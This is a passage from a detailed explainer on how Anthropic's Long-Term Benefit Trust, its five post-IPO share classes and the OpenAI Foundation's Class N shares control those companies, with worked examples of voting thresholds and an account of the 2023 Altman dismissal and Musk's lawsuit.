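| Employees' common | 100 | none | cannot block |
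| All | 600 | 360 | |

Suppose an investor who wants to overrule the trust buys all 400 non-voting shares. The investor now owns 40% of the company but has no votes. The combined vote still requires 85% of the 600 votes, or 510, all from other shareholders.

Someone who holds 91 voting shares, which is 9.1% of the company and 15.2% of the votes, can stop the combined vote because everyone else together has only 509. Holding 90 shares, exactly 15% of the votes, would not be enough.

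Such a block may not be enough, because the trust's opponents can try the separate votes instead. If the 91 shares are employees' common stock, they have no effect on those votes, and opponents can win with 360 votes, 60% of the total. If they are "other voting preferred" shares, their holder can block both ways of overruling the trust, since the rest of that group would have only 149 of the 180 votes required. The founders can also block both. A holder of 31 Series A shares, 3.1% of the company, can block the separate votes but not the combined one.

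A shareholder can also lose a blocking stake without selling anything. If the company issues ten new voting shares to other people, the total rises from 600 votes to 610, and 85% of that is 518.5. Everyone other than the holder of 91 shares then has 519 votes, just enough to overrule the trust. The board decides whether to issue shares, so a trust that has filled a majority of the board seats could prevent this, but a trust that has left some of its seats empty might not be able to.

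A sale can have the same effect if it gives votes to shares that had none, as sales of Anthropic Class N shares to unaffiliated buyers now generally do. If the investor with 400 non-voting shares sold them all to one such buyer, the total would rise to 1,000 votes, and the buyer would hold 40% of them. The buyer could then block the combined vote on its own, and the holder of 91 shares no longer could.

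A sale therefore matters to the trust when it changes who can meet or block a threshold. FTX's estate sold nearly 8% of Anthropic, but if the shares carried no votes, as seems likely, they didn't count toward any threshold while FTX held them. A much smaller sale of Series A stock could have mattered more. The rules also favour the trust's supporters, who need only a modest stake in the right class of stock, while its opponents need a very large coalition.

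### The September 2026 charter

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, while preparing for its listing. In the amended charter, loops found no provision letting other shareholders override the trust. Anthropic could convert the Class T share into ordinary common stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders agreed.

This may not be the large gain for the trust that it appears to be. Morley and colleagues had explained that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between Anthropic and the trust all allowed the same kinds of amendment. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also act alone. An override could therefore have disappeared from the charter but survived in the trust agreement, and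 loops assumes that it did.

An override in the trust agreement would be just as dangerous to the trustees. If shareholders could rewrite the agreement so that they chose the trustees themselves, the Class T share would keep all its rights under the charter. The trust would still elect four of the seven directors, but on the shareholders' behalf. The requirement for 75% of the directors to approve a charter amendment might not apply, because nobody would have amended the charter.

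The 2026 charter may also have changed less than it seems. Stein-Perlman had noticed two provisions of the earlier charter that appeared to keep Class T in existence until the trust chose to convert it, and to prevent Anthropic from disempowering the trust while Class T existed. That would mean shareholders could never have used the charter's thresholds against the trust's will. He called this reading "crazy" and suspected that he had misunderstood the document, and no court has had to decide whether it is correct.

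When loops examined the charter in early October, the trust agreement and a separate Voting Agreement were still unpublished. The charter allows the trust to join the Voting Agreement, which could in principle oblige it to elect particular people. Under new rules that came with the listing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone not committed to its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

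### Whether the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman first set out his doubts in a 2024 AI Lab Watch post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before he had seen the charter. He argued that shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent, and that nobody outside the company knew how many shareholders it would take. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to do it. They might never need to, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid doing anything shareholders disliked.

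He also suspected that the details would look bad, because Anthropic could easily have published a percentage and had not done so. He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and report on it. He did not think the trust should necessarily have as much power as possible, and he accepted that another group might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

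Morley and colleagues defend the override on similar grounds, calling it "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". The trustees choose their own successors and have no money at stake, and the arrangement was untried at a company like this, so someone had to be able to stop them if they used their power foolishly. The lawyers add that the required majority grows as Anthropic gains experience with the trust and its technology becomes more powerful.

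This is a good argument for having some check on the trustees, but a weaker one for giving it to shareholders. Shareholders have the most to lose financially when the trust does what Anthropic created it to do, such as supporting directors who want to hold back a profitable but dangerous model. They could overrule the trust's good decisions as well as its bad ones. The main protection against this is that the thresholds for overruling the trust are very high, and for much of its life the founders probably had to agree. The founders would then be the real safeguard, and the trust would be least useful in a dispute with them.

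The charter answered several of Stein-Perlman's questions. Anthropic had not said what the thresholds were, but those in the charter turned out to be high. After trying to work out who held which shares, he wrote that he now tentatively thought them "super reasonable". Amazon and Google hold no votes, so they could not have met the thresholds alone or together. He also worried less about shareholders' right to enforce the trust after being told that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this.

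Public documents do not show how much of the trust's security depended on the trust agreement, whether the Voting Agreement limited the trust's choice of directors, or why its first appointment was late. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that is ineffective in practice. The evidence on design has mostly been reassuring, apart from the missing agreements. The long vacancies, which better documents would not have filled, are a reason to worry about practice.

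### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

The trust has no public record of opposing Anthropic's managers, whether by removing a director, refusing to approve a risk report or criticising a company decision. When Robinson left in January 2026, he said he was impressed by how well the leaders' commitment to safety and public benefit had endured. The next month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind, and no trustee is known to have objected in public.

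The trustees may have agreed with the managers. Anthropic picked the first trustees and has a say in discussions about new ones, so the trustees are likely to share much of its outlook. They may also have objected privately and got their way. A trust that works well might never have to remove anyone, because managers would consult it early and drop plans it opposed. But the public record would look the same if the trust were too weak or too cautious to object.

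The trust's influence is easier to see in the board's membership. By October 2026 the board had a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, both apparently chosen by the trust, and Hastings was the lead independent director. They can question a release before it happens. A better test of the trust's influence would be a case in which its directors wanted to delay an important model and the founders did not, but no such case is publicly known.

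## Anthropic's stock market listing and its five share classes

The trust kept its majority of board seats when Anthropic went public, but the co-founders gained a new power. Under the plan in its prospectus, Anthropic would issue the founders' Class F share, with 50.1% of the general vote, immediately before completing the sale. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

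### What the public bought

Anthropic first planned to offer 825 million Class A shares, then raised the number to 980 million, worth about $81 billion. Existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of them, according to Anthropic (2026). The underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, could buy another 147 million from the company, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that they had bought them all. This brought the public offering to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that before expenses, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

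About 98% of the offering consisted of new shares sold by Anthropic. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell to $88.91 the next day.

The number of votes the public bought has to be estimated. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares with economic rights. Roughly 6 billion of these are Anthropic Class N shares, held by Amazon, Google, the other buyers in the private sale and the Public Benefit Fund, which received 846.8 million shares from Anthropic. That leaves about 12 billion Class A shares, or fewer if other investors also hold Anthropic Class N. In the table, the percentages for Amazon and Google come from the final prospectus, as Zinner reports them, and most of the other figures are estimates.

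| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | General vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.6 billion Class N | 14.6% | none |
| Google | 2.4 billion Class N | 13.4% | none |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.8 billion Class N | 5% | none |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.1 billion Class A | 6% | 5% |
| The seven co-founders | 1.7 billion Class A | 9% | 7% |
| The co-founders' company | one Class F | none | 50.1% |
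| Other Class A holders | 9.2 billion Class A | 51% | 38% |

Counting their Class A shares, the founders have about 57% of the general vote when they agree. Everyone who bought in the public offering has about 5% combined.

### The five classes

All five classes are common stock, but only Class A trades on Nasdaq. The table draws on the cover page of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October and on Lichtenberg's account.

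| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes | Conversion or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff | Full | One per share in the general vote | Cannot convert |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only | Holder loses it on joining a rival |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders |
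| N | Strategic investors | Full | None, except where the law requires | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust | None | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No expiry date |

The founders' voting power barely depends on how many shares they keep. A co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F, according to Lichtenberg. A co-founder who started with 240 million shares would have 4.8 million left, worth about $400 million at the listing price. If all seven co-founders did this, they would control a majority of the general vote while owning about 0.2% of the company.

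According to Popular AI, the seven are the Amodei siblings, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not among them and has no part in the controlling vote. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

### Who elects the directors

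Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills those three seats, and the trust fills the other four, according to Zinner. Because Class F has a majority of the general vote, the founders choose three directors whenever they agree.

Razavi's board seat was the only one reserved for investors. They can still vote on who fills it, but the founders can now outvote them. Outside shareholders therefore lost the one seat they could count on as Anthropic took on a very large number of new shareholders.

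Neither Class F nor Class A votes count in elections for the trust's four board seats. To get one of the trust's directors, such as Reed Hastings, off the board, a founder would have to persuade the trustees.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board candidates. According to KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, but they don't need its agreement.

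### The trust's fourth seat and the employee vote

Zinner reports that one of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval. The nominating committee can apparently refuse the trust's candidate for that seat and send the matter to the employees, who would presumably vote with their Class E shares. This may be why Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

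A single seat matters because the trust's majority is only one seat. For example, suppose the trust nominates a scientist known to favour long delays before releasing new models. The committee refuses, and the employees take its side. The trust must then find somebody more acceptable or leave the seat empty. If the seat stays empty, the trust and the founders have three directors each. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive's extra vote broke most ties. If Anthropic kept that rule when it went public, the founders could neutralise the trust's majority by blocking one candidate.

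The employees might well support the trust instead. Many people joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety, and the co-founders cannot vote as employees because they do not get Class E shares. But most employees own stock whose value could fall if a model is released late, and the managers on the other side of the dispute decide their pay and promotion. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board in 2023. They had to threaten to resign to get their way, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote.

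### Changing or ending the trust

The earlier charter gave outside investors a part in overruling the trust by letting preferred shareholders vote on it separately. None of the listed company's five share classes is preferred stock, so that rule no longer fits the share structure.

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can now overrule the trust. If he is right, that power has moved from a broad coalition that included investors to Anthropic's founders and employees.

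The cover page of the prospectus supports part of his reading. Class F votes only on matters that go to shareholders generally, so the founders cannot overrule the trust with that share alone. A separate class of stock for employees votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Since the founders already win general votes, the employees' votes would make sense only where the founders' majority is not enough, and the most obvious example is the trust's powers.

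It is less clear whether the founders and employees could rewrite the trust's powers or abolish it, which would be a much bigger step than refusing one director. A charter amendment ordinarily starts with the board, where the trust's four directors could decline to propose it. The founders would need to win over one of them, or wait for a vacancy and rely on the chief executive's extra vote. An amendment to the trust agreement might not need board approval, and loops inferred before the listing that this agreement contained the power to dismantle the trust. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore well supported for the one seat, and plausible but less certain for the trust as a whole.

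If the power to override the trust belongs to founders and employees rather than investors, a wealthy buyer could not assemble the votes to use it, because nobody can buy Class E or Class F shares on Nasdaq. The trust would be safer from whoever buys Amazon's stake, but more exposed to the managers whose decisions it is meant to check.

### When the founders disagree or leave

A majority of the founders in Founder LLC must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so they do not change the result. For example, if the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal to publish more safety tests, 60% of the Class F votes would also go in favour and 40% against, and the proposal would still pass by 60 to 40.

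Deadlocks should be rare at first. If all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side must have at least four votes. They could deadlock only if a founder abstained, or if they split among three or more candidates for a board seat. Once one founder has left, the other six can split three to three, and public shareholders would then decide.

Further departures could also concentrate control. If only three founders remained at the company, two of them, such as the Amodei siblings, would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

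Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. The Class A holders then have the whole general vote. According to KSL, the board also splits into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors face election each year. A shareholder who had just bought a majority of the Class A stock might need two or three years of elections to fill all the general seats. Under Delaware law, shareholders can usually remove directors on such a board early only for cause, such as serious misconduct.

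Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. It would be the only body able to choose a majority of the board, and the three general seats would depend on the votes of scattered shareholders. This assumes that nobody has weakened the trust before then. The founders, with the employees' help, have the most power to do that while Class F still exists.

### If Amazon sold a tenth of Anthropic

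Suppose Amazon sells *s* of its Anthropic Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, for whom they become Class A, and *A* Class A shares already exist. While the founders agree, the buyer's part of the general vote is:

0.499 × *s* / (*A* + *s*)

The sale increases the number of Class A shares, so *s* appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A tenth of Anthropic is about 1.8 billion shares, which would cost $149 billion at the listing price. If there are already 12 billion Class A shares, the buyer would own 1.8 billion of 13.8 billion, or 13.0% of the class. Multiplying that share by 0.499 gives 6.5% of the general vote.

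If the founders deadlock, the buyer still casts 6.5% of the vote directly. The Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, which adds about another 6.5%, so the buyer has as much influence as it would with 13.0% of the vote. If Class F has expired, the buyer casts 13.0% directly. The table also shows what would happen if Amazon sold its whole stake of about 2.6 billion shares to one buyer.

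| | Buyer of a tenth of Anthropic | Buyer of Amazon's whole stake | Who decides the three general seats | Seats the trust fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders united | 6.5% | 8.9% | Founders | 4 |
| Founders divided | 13.0% in effect | 17.8% in effect | Class A holders | 4 |
| Class F expired | 13.0% | 17.8% | Class A holders | 4 |

These results depend on the estimate of 12 billion Class A shares. If there were 10 billion, the buyer of a tenth would have 7.6% while the founders agreed and 15.3% otherwise.

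The trust fills four of the seven board seats in every case because Class A shares have no vote on them. Even someone who bought every Class A share after Class F expired would choose only the other three directors. If one buyer took all of Amazon's and Google's shares, about 17 billion shares would have votes, and the buyer would need 8.5 billion of them for a majority. Those would cost about $700 billion at $83 each. A smaller stake might be enough in practice, since many small shareholders do not vote.

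The buyer of a tenth would still have more say than Amazon has now. It could vote on shareholder proposals and help to elect three directors if the founders disagreed. After Class F expired, the buyer would have 13.0% of the votes, slightly more than the seven founders combined, even if they had kept all their Class A shares. If they had given away 80%, as they have pledged, they would have less than 3% of the votes.

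### Protection from investors and concentration of power

Anthropic prepared the founders' extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, two people told The Information in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In an ordinary listed company, an investor unhappy about a delayed product can buy a few percent of the shares, recruit other shareholders and threaten to replace directors. At Anthropic, outside investors can't carry out that threat while the founders are united. Anthropic argued in its prospectus that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reported.

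Investors have become used to such terms, though many large investors have opposed them for years. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because only the most sought-after companies can demand such terms. Ritter also measured returns to shareholders, which are a poor guide to whether founders use their freedom to be careful.

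The same votes would protect the founders from shareholders who wanted more caution. If a group of pension funds thought Anthropic was releasing models too quickly, it could own most of the Class A stock and still lose every general vote. It also could not remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, because only the board could do that, and the trust's directors would need to lead the effort. Popular AI points out that the structure leaves judgements about safety, access and acceptable uses to a small group, whoever buys the shares.

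Dismissal might not end a founder's power either. If Founder LLC lets dismissed founders remain members, Amodei could still help elect three of the directors who supervise his successor. If dismissal ends membership, the board could end Class F by dismissing five of the seven founders from Anthropic. That would be a drastic step, because other staff could leave with them.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Class F makes the founders' control last, but it doesn't bind them to such a commitment. They can keep a costly promise without fear of losing a shareholder vote, or they can drop it. Nine months before the public could buy its shares, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause development, so a retreat of that kind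 doesn't require pressure from public shareholders.

Class F also cannot protect the founders from a fall in the share price. On the second day of trading, the price fell from about $97 to $88.91, reducing the company's value by roughly $150 billion. Each founder had Class A shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price, most of it pledged to charity, and thousands of employees had a large part of their savings in the same stock. A lower price also means Anthropic must issue more shares to raise the same amount for computing power. A shareholder who wanted a model released sooner could not outvote the founders but could sell, and if enough others did the same, the founders' and employees' shares would lose value.

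## The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had more formal power over their chief executive than Anthropic's trust has over Dario Amodei. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the organisation, they owed no duty to investors, and no shareholder could vote them out. They dismissed Sam Altman but took him back within five days.

### The dismissal of November 2023

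The board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, four of the six members, Sutskever and the three outsiders, voted to remove Altman.

Witnesses gave more of the background in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed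 'chaos'* (2026) reported. When a lawyer asked Altman whether business associates had called him deceptive, he replied that he had "heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The testimony fits the outside review's finding that trust had broken down. But the two explanations, lost trust and safety concerns, overlap, because a board that learns of a launch from social media can't supervise its safety.

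McCauley said in a deposition that she had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Formally, she was right, since Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. But the board was vulnerable because it needed the staff to keep working, and Microsoft could employ them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal the company had a backup plan to take OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff into an organisation that Microsoft controlled, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella said he feared that employees would leave "en masse", which would have hurt Microsoft too. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and taken on what he called "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire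 reported. He also said that the directors never explained the dismissal to him.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Many of them had money at stake. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer for staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, around three times the valuation in an earlier tender, and buyers were unlikely to pay that for a collapsing company. But Sutskever also signed, days after voting for the dismissal, and the board had given the staff almost no reasons for it. Loyalty, confusion and the tender all encouraged employees to sign, so nobody can say how many would have signed without the tender.

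Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman then resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. The jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors, according to Courthouse News. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he personally vetted and approved the new members, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. That is an opposing lawyer's account, and the texts do not establish that Microsoft had a veto. They do show Nadella, whose company was an investor without a vote, discussing who should join a charity's board with Altman, the executive whom that board was meant to supervise.

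### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. SoftBank later gave OpenAI a financial reason to finish restructuring by the end of 2025, but OpenAI also needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has charitable assets. Both supervise charities in their states.

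Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, under pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In late October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for a list of commitments.

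When the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit had reportedly held about 2% of the earlier company, but it had also been entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. It gave up that claim for a larger ordinary stake. OpenAI has never disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a good exchange.

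The Foundation also received a warrant, which lets it obtain more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that target, the more shares the Foundation gets. If OpenAI issued no new stock in the meantime, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion.

A tax filing valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion and its warrant for further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates who had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, warns that the warrant rewards the Foundation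 for favouring speed where the public might need caution.

### What OpenAI Class N controls

The Foundation's power comes from its OpenAI Class N shares and not from the size of its stake. While the Foundation holds Class N, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

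- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets;
- issue more Class N, or other shares that vote on electing directors, apart from some Class B stock;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the holder of Class N.

Shareholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove OpenAI's directors. According to *Not For Private Gain*, the company's charter lets two-thirds of shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or two directors on a board of seven. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director who seemed too cautious but could not install one they preferred.

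OpenAI's charter also makes an exception to the usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Suppose a model with a dangerous flaw would earn $5 billion if OpenAI released it now. The directors may not count that money as a benefit to shareholders, but they could still consider it by arguing that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful developers and so serve its mission.

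The rule also depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. The charter doesn't define the term, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026). Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule doesn't explicitly cover matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission can also conflict.

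The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. It can halt releases and demand safeguards, and a contract with the company gives it an effective right of approval over actions that concern safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The board resolution of 15 September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority was unpublished when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release it.

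A few part-time directors will struggle to check the work of thousands of employees, so Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. The Foundation can get some of this help from the company, which must give it reasonable access to researchers, models and unpublished research without charge. The Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs. However, researchers on loan from the company might be reluctant to recommend halting their employer's model.

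### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation reviewed a decision by that board, seven of its eight directors would be reviewing their own board's decision.

OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance". The attorneys general accepted most of it but required annual training to remind directors who serve on both boards of their separate duties. They also required a second Foundation director to leave the company's board within a year of the restructuring, a deadline that fell in October 2026.

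That second director could matter a great deal in a dispute over the chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to agree to dismiss him, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes evidence from the Musk trial. The old structure required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board.

While Kolter is the only Foundation director who is not on the company's board, that board has six non-employee directors. Four of them must vote to dismiss Altman, so three can block his dismissal. Once a second Foundation director leaves the company's board, it will have five non-employee directors. Dismissal will still take four votes, so two directors will be enough to block it.

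But the Foundation can get around them by replacing the company's directors. Suppose three of the five want to dismiss Altman and two refuse. On the Foundation's board, those three could vote with Kolter and the other Foundation-only director, giving them five of the eight votes. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, as boards ordinarily do, they could replace the two who refused. Before the second director moved, those three and Kolter would have had only four of the eight votes.

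Under the new bylaw, the three non-employee directors could still have dismissed Altman in 2023, even without Sutskever, because all three voted against him. The bylaw also would not have helped them keep the staff.

### How the Foundation could lose control

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether the Foundation ever gives up its Class N shares. The directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, and could breach them by giving up control merely because somebody offered a high price. But the Foundation has no outside shareholders to stop them, so the main check is the attorneys general, who can go to court.

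The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the rights of Class N, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count unless it discloses all the material facts. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Surrendering Class N is not on the list, although it would presumably count as a change of control.

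This is much more time than the five days' notice that Anthropic's trust was due under its earlier charter. But an attorney general who disliked a transaction could not veto it, and would have to persuade OpenAI to change it or ask a court to intervene. A later attorney general might also be less interested, and could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum.

### New investment and share sales

Investors cannot remove the Foundation's power to appoint directors by buying new stock, but they can make it easier for shareholders other than the Foundation to dismiss the directors it appoints. Suppose the company starts with 1,000 common shares, each with one vote on removing directors, and the Foundation owns 260 of them. The company then sells 250 new shares to investors. Later the Foundation sells 100 of its shares, and finally the remaining 160.

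| | Foundation's shares | Foundation's stake | Directors it appoints | Part of the other shares needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 260 of 1,000 | 26.0% | All | 90% |
| After the new investment | 260 of 1,250 | 20.8% | All | 84% |
| After it sells 100 shares | 160 of 1,250 | 12.8% | All | 77% |
| After it sells the rest | none | 0% | All | 67% |

At the start, other shareholders need 667 of the 740 votes that the Foundation does not hold, or about 90%, to remove a director. Once the Foundation has sold all its shares, they need 834 of 1,250, or about 67%, which is still difficult but much easier. Selling the shares therefore makes the Foundation's chosen directors easier to remove, but the Foundation can still choose every replacement.

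The Foundation's actual stake has probably fallen already. Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia agreed to invest a total of $110 billion in 2026. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that is about 13% of the company, enough to reduce a 26% stake to around 23%.

The Foundation will probably sell some of its OpenAI stock, because nearly all its wealth is in that stock. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which includes technical work on the risks of AI. To raise $25 billion at the current valuation, the Foundation would have to sell about 3% of OpenAI, unless it borrowed or found donors.

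Bracy and Aguilar point out that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. They present this as a risk to investors, who would own a company run by people with no financial interest in its share price. But it could improve safety, because a Foundation that held cash instead of stock could stop a release without reducing the value of its endowment. Anthropic's trustees similarly have no stock to lose. However, the Foundation would still have the warrant, and if it sold only a small part of its stake, it would still depend on the share price.

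Until OpenAI goes public, the Foundation must find private buyers for any shares it sells. This gives it a reason to want a listing even when delay might be safer. Its grants create another conflict of interest, because funding technical research into AI risks could uncover expensive problems with OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation will avoid funding such work.

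### Musk's bid and lawsuit

In February 2025, a group led by Musk made an unsolicited offer of about $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which then included its control of OpenAI, and the board refused. Weeks earlier, the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive a stake worth about $30 billion under the original restructuring plan. The bid made that figure look low, since an outsider was offering about three times as much for what the nonprofit would give up. The final stake was worth $130 billion, but the bid may explain only a little of the increase, because OpenAI's valuation had risen sharply by then and two attorneys general had been negotiating on the nonprofit's behalf.

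The bid may also have influenced the design of OpenAI Class N. The Financial Times reported later that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover. Not For Private Gain cites this report as a reason for caution. If most Foundation directors were loyal primarily to the company, their appointment power would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

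Musk also tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of breaching its charitable trust and enriching themselves. In January 2026 he sought only money, more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would have had to pay to him personally, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). By the trial, he wanted tens of billions in damages, the reversal of the October 2025 conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. A court order could have changed both OpenAI's leaders and its ownership without anyone selling a share.

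On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported her saying that there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

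The verdict removed a threat to the new structure but did not approve it. The claims were filed too late, so the jury never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped anyone breach a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The decision does not stop an attorney general from enforcing the 2025 commitments. In response to a public records request, the California attorney general's office told Bracy and Aguilar's coalition that it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

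### OpenAI's plans for a listing

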